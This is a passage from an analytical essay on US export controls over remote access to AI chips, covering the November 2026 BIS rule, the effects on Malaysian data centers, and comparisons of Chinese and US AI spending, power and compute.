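But they acknowledge their opponents' concerns. Chinese labs use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, and Nvidia knows this and helps the labs get more out of its GPUs. Remote access therefore helps Chinese companies develop advanced models, including the ones that US startups use.

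For these reasons Patel and colleagues oppose the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring the remote use of controlled chips under export law. The House of Representatives had already passed it when they wrote. They prefer restrictions like those in the MATCH Act, a bill aimed at the equipment China needs to make chips. This fits their wider argument that limits on equipment slow China's own chip production, whereas a ban on renting gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

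They also favor limits by country, like those in the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which the government never enforced. That rule gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government.

Such quotas would have been a serious problem for Johor. A 600 MW cluster of H100s would hold about 400,000 chips, eight times the basic quota for all of Malaysia. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the rule would hurt landlords in places like Johor and reduce China's access to GPUs. But SemiAnalysis thought worldwide chip shipments might hardly fall, because large US cloud companies would take over much of the business. Patel's preferred policy would also restrict Chinese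 companies, but mainly by limiting where chips go and who owns them.

One argument for closing remote access is that the old rules were inconsistent. The United States did not let ByteDance buy a B200 anywhere in the world, but let it use thousands of them in Malaysia. A developer can train a model on chips it does not own, so if the controls are meant to limit the models China can build, renting defeats that purpose almost as thoroughly as buying. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

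Threatening to cut off access also gives the United States influence only over future models, because a lab can copy a finished model back to China before losing access to the GPUs. Chinese companies can prepare for a cutoff by building up their supply of computing power at home.

How easily chips can be monitored depends on who owns them. Oracle is a large US company that has to answer to US officials. Megaspeed was a little-known company with a loan from its customer, and Nvidia could not at first locate all of Megaspeed's chips. Oracle also keeps the rental income from its GPUs, whereas Americans profit mainly from selling the hardware when a foreign company owns it.

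The argument about Chinese chips is weak for now because Huawei already cannot meet demand. Opponents of remote access therefore have the better case on large training clusters, at least while China is short of chips. Patel's case is stronger for US-owned data centers, where supervision is most realistic, and for amounts of computing power too small to add much to China's ability to train leading models.

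### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap without waiting for Congress, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some overseas data centers. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. It justifies the rule by arguing that advanced models could help a rival develop weapons,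 conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

The rule treats computing power as significant above 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 300 to 330 of the faster B200s, depending on the version. That many B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and use about 0.7 MW. The Aolani deal is more than 100 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026) concluded in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule covers almost any AI data center with Chinese customers.

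Splitting a large deal among small sites might not avoid the rule, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that share work and data over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs more Nvidia chips but might not deter one that plans to buy no more.

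Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries likely places for diverting chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. Oracle can therefore still bring GPUs to Johor for a German or Japanese customer without a licence, but it needs one to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

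This part of the rule resembles the country limits that Patel prefers, especially since it favors US owners. He mainly disagrees with the part that depends on who the customer is.

The remote-access requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This exemption matters most to ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing videos for each user, and could help Alibaba's shopping sites. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same GPU can be used to rank videos or train a chatbot. A data center operator would need to know what its customer is running, as well as who the customer is.

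### Effects up to early December 2026

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Some of the slowdown since then may therefore come from Nvidia's own policy.

By early December, the clearest effects were on new projects. Nanos and colleagues cited reports that Dell and Supermicro had told Southeast Asian customers they could not ship servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. According to the news site AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule.

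Banks have also become cautious. Faisal relayed Bloomberg's finding that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, with no reported cancellations. The two dollar figures may cover some of the same projects, so adding them could count those projects twice.

SemiAnalysis's account of the business helps explain the lenders' caution. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that a developer typically needs seven to nine years to recover the cost of a data center, while smaller cloud companies usually rent out GPUs for two or three years at a time. Lenders already had to trust that someone would renew, and now they must also trust that BIS will license the Chinese customer. The forecast of 4 GW by 2029 also depends on those licensing decisions.

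In response, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to the Reuters report that Slashdot quoted. Chinese chips are scarce and rising in price, so the money will probably buy less computing power than the companies planned. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train models in China and run the finished ones overseas, AIAIAI.FYI reported. Running them overseas would still require licences for all but small sites, because the threshold counts computing power used for either training or running models.

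One large opening remains because Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues pointed out in December. ByteDance may already have computing power there, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed in 2025 that it had several sizeable US deals with Oracle, notably in Northern Virginia.

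## How Chinese and US spending and training capacity compare

The November 2026 rule took effect during a spending boom. Everlyn and colleagues put the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three companies had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more than their businesses brought in. Alibaba accounted for about half of the $20 billion, spending 67.7 billion yuan (李, *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期*, 2026).

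Alibaba's capex fell to $7.5 billion in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent's rose to 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than five times what it was a year earlier, according to Now財經's *【騰訊AI燒錢】第3季資本開支飆逾5倍* (2026). Together, the two companies spent nearly as much as all three had in the previous quarter.

Reports on ByteDance's spending rely on anonymous sources. In August, 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was considering capex of $70 billion for 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027. ByteDance had already raised its 2026 plan by at least 25% in the spring, partly because memory had become more expensive, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). Its first-half profit reportedly fell to $20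 billion as AI spending grew, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Banks are still willing to lend to the company and offered more than it borrowed, according to Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026).

At their second-quarter rate, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend $80 billion in a year. ByteDance's $70 billion would bring the Chinese total to about $150 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to the same Bloomberg report. That is nearly five times the Chinese total. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent only half as much in the first quarter as in the second, the ratio would be slightly above 5 to 1.

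The gap between individual companies matters more for training, because each company trains its own models. The four US companies would spend an average of about $180 billion each. ByteDance would spend about 40% of that, and the other three Chinese companies would average 15%.

### What the capex figures leave out

Tencent's accounts show how much a company can spend on computing power outside its capex. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元* (2026) put Tencent's third-quarter free cash flow at minus 69.1 billion yuan, and said it would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing power. So the prepayments must have been about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capex. Tencent recorded them in its operating cash flow, so they were probably for computing power it will rent.

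Even if Tencent made prepayments of that size every quarter, adding them to the Chinese total would only reduce the ratio to about 3.6 to 1. The prepayments are also likely to shrink, since Tencent's management called the recent ones abnormally high and expected capex to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

Some of the US companies' spending also serves Chinese customers. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ByteDance could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Google as well as from Oracle. If Google buys chips and rents them to ByteDance, the cost appears in Alphabet's capex, although ByteDance uses them.

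Prices distort the comparison because construction is much cheaper in China, but chips cost more for the speed they offer. TrendForce reported a price of 80,000 yuan, or about $12,000, for Huawei's 950PR. That chip is half as fast as an H100, so it costs $24,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it costs $16,000 per H100-equivalent.

Capex also covers items that have little to do with AI. Tencent's includes land, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher component prices and to CPUs for AI agents. The US figures include spending on computing power that will arrive years later. Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026) that a large part of Google's spending went to deposits on turbines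 for 2028 and 2029 and to building data centers for 2027.

How long the Chinese boom will last is uncertain. On the day the US rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing power (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). He still expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in late 2028 as more T-Head chips became available.

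### Electric power and buildings

China is closer to the United States in data-center power than in spending. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026 and count over 24 GW in China, about 43% as much. The Chinese figure leaves out roughly 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that developers have only announced.

Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because many data center landlords are unlisted. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and September 2026, so an analyst who relied on their accounts would miss most of the market.

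Both national totals include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. Patel estimated in March that the United States would add about 20 GW of capacity in 2026, nearly as much as China's total.

ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's capacity, or nearly 5 GW, by SemiAnalysis's count. Patel said the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 GW each in March and would reach 5 GW or more by the end of the year. These totals aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic use most of their capacity for AI, while ByteDance also needs servers to store videos and deliver them to hundreds of millions of people.

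China's advantage is in construction. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab with a planned IT capacity of 800 MW. Its owner, the wind-turbine maker Envision, finished the first 120 MW in August 2026, within a year and at a fifth of US costs. Envision plans to complete the campus by the end of 2027 for two internet companies, which the article's free section does not name.

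Several things explain the speed and the price. Nearly 30,000 construction workers were working on 22 data center projects in the surrounding industrial zone. Envision supplies Galaxy from its own wind farms over a dedicated power line, and makes much of the electrical equipment. Galaxy also has no central chiller plant, which most US data centers have. Tan and colleagues add that returns on such projects are thin and Envision benefits mainly from new demand for its power and equipment. Some of the saving may therefore exist because the developer accepts low profits, and it might not last if lenders or shareholders wanted more.

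A cheap building lowers only part of the cost of an AI data center and cannot make up for slow chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied another site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Using Epoch's method based on cooling equipment, they estimated that four buildings had 286 MW of IT capacity, and they found signs that three were operating. They assumed that Huawei had filled these with the mix of chips it was selling four months before each building opened.

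This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because nobody outside Huawei has seen the racks. Even so, Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, which roughly equals Epoch's total for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and offshore chips.

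If the four Horinger buildings are similar in size, the three in operation have about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site full of Nvidia B200s would have about 1,200 per megawatt. At Horinger's rate, the finished Galaxy campus would have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, compared with 960,000 if its tenants could fill it with B200s.

### Estimates of China's total computing power

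In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the United States had more than 70% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That share depends on whether a B200 chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance counts as American, Malaysian or Chinese.

A newer estimate counts it as Chinese. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or used remotely:

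| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. This is consistent with a US share above 70%, since Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia also have chips.

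ChinaTalk estimated that Alibaba's chip designer, T-Head, had sold 470,000 chips and Baidu's, Kunlunxin, had sold 200,000. These chips are slow, so together they have the computing power of only about 96,000 H100s. The 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's reported deal with Aolani would provide almost as much.

In a companion ChinaTalk article with the same title, Nick Corvino estimated that China had bought 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the work its chips have to do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation and other services needed 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 431,000 after allowing for idle time. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then divided that total by 20%, the share of all purchased chips he assumed were in use at any moment.

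The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He also seems to have allowed for idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. By his figures, the chips in use at an average moment equal about 270,000 H100s, with training runs averaged over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives a total of only about 1.4 million.

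The chip count is therefore the better guide, though smuggling could change it considerably. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 GW of restricted chips (1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents) instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the total to between 3.4 million and 4.2 million, still within the published range.

Smuggled and remotely used chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's count, close to Grunewald's estimate of "almost half". Export controls and their enforcement therefore affect about half of what Chinese developers use. This helps explain why a rule about Malaysian data centers could make Alibaba reconsider its plans.

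Chinese companies could probably use the remote chips for large training runs despite the delay in sending data over long distances, though ChinaTalk doubted it. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can all sit in one building in Johor while the engineers work in Beijing. Chinese limits on exporting user data are a more serious obstacle.

### Patel's view of Chinese training capacity

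Dylan Patel argued in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China could make up for some of its chip shortage by pooling its chips. He said that US developers were building clusters of 100,000 GPUs, while no Chinese company was publicly known to have one that large. But China was legally importing more than a million H20s and similar chips a year, and the government could send them all to one company. He thought China could build a gigawatt site in about six months.

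He also thought that giving every chip to a national champion could crush small, inventive developers such as DeepSeek and leave fewer teams able to try out their own ideas. A million H20s would also have provided only as much computing power as 150,000 H100s, because an H20 runs at 15% of an H100's speed. That is one and a half times the computing power of one of the US clusters he described.

China has not pooled its chips in this way. Cottier and Bye searched its main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Galaxy's first 120 MW took most of a year, so a gigawatt in six months looks optimistic, although a government in a hurry could build faster than a commercial developer.

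By March 2026, Patel was more concerned with how fast each side was growing. He said OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 10 GW by the end of 2027, and that Chinese developers were adding computing power much more slowly. If all 10 GW ran B200s, each company would have about 12 million H100-equivalents, over four times ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. The 10 GW figure is a forecast, and older chips would lower the total, but even half as much would be over twice ChinaTalk's estimate.

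Another reason he expected the gap between US and Chinese models to widen is that distillation becomes harder as US companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which Chinese developers can do to improve their models.

Patel would not predict when China might make more chips than the West and its Asian partners. That depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. He was sure that China would be making its own deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, and guessed it would make about 100 a year, while the Dutch company ASML already made hundreds. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines. He thought China would have working versions of these by 2030 but would not yet make many.

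Patel's longer-term forecast depends on whether AI investment pays off quickly. If it does, US companies can put their profits into more computing power and pull further ahead. If returns disappoint, China gains time to build a complete chip industry at home and could eventually overtake them. Patel agreed with the host's summary that the US wins if AI advances quickly and China wins if AI advances slowly, but added that the US could win without human-level AI.

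This argument is persuasive for the next few years, when the size of the computing gap is hard to dispute. It is weaker for the longer term, as Patel admitted when he called his figure for Chinese machines a shot in the dark. SemiAnalysis's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output was also much too low, which is a reason to be cautious about its pessimism about Chinese chips.

### Scarce chips and the Chinese models of 2026

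In September 2025, Patel and his SemiAnalysis colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's R2 and V4 models would already have been out without export controls. They also blamed Huawei chips for DeepSeek's training difficulties. They wrote that Alibaba and Moonshot had concentrated on text because they lacked the computing power for large models that also handle images and other media.

ByteDance could get around the problem by training in the United States. Patel and colleagues wrote that it trained its Seed models there on a US cloud, though they named neither the cloud nor the model versions. The claim fits SemiAnalysis's belief that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Virginia. It is also compatible with the later report that ByteDance pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese chips, since Seed is a family of models.

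A year later the shortage looked less damaging to the models themselves. Everlyn and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that China "sits at the frontier of the global model race". They cited GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and called ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max the same month, which was no longer limited to text and handled images and other media better.

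This is hard to reconcile with Patel's prediction in March that the gap would widen. The word "frontier" is also generous, since the strongest general models are still American, and the article was advertising a paid dataset. But the new models show that Chinese developers are not far behind despite having much less computing power. Rented GPUs, distillation and more efficient training could each explain part of this, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. It also does not rule out that the same developers would have released better models sooner with more chips.

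The shortage may do more harm after a model is trained, because every answer uses computing power. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek deliberately served its R1 model slowly to save chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alibaba division that develops Qwen and its apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion, three times the loss a year earlier, 饶 reported. Alibaba blamed heavier investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app.
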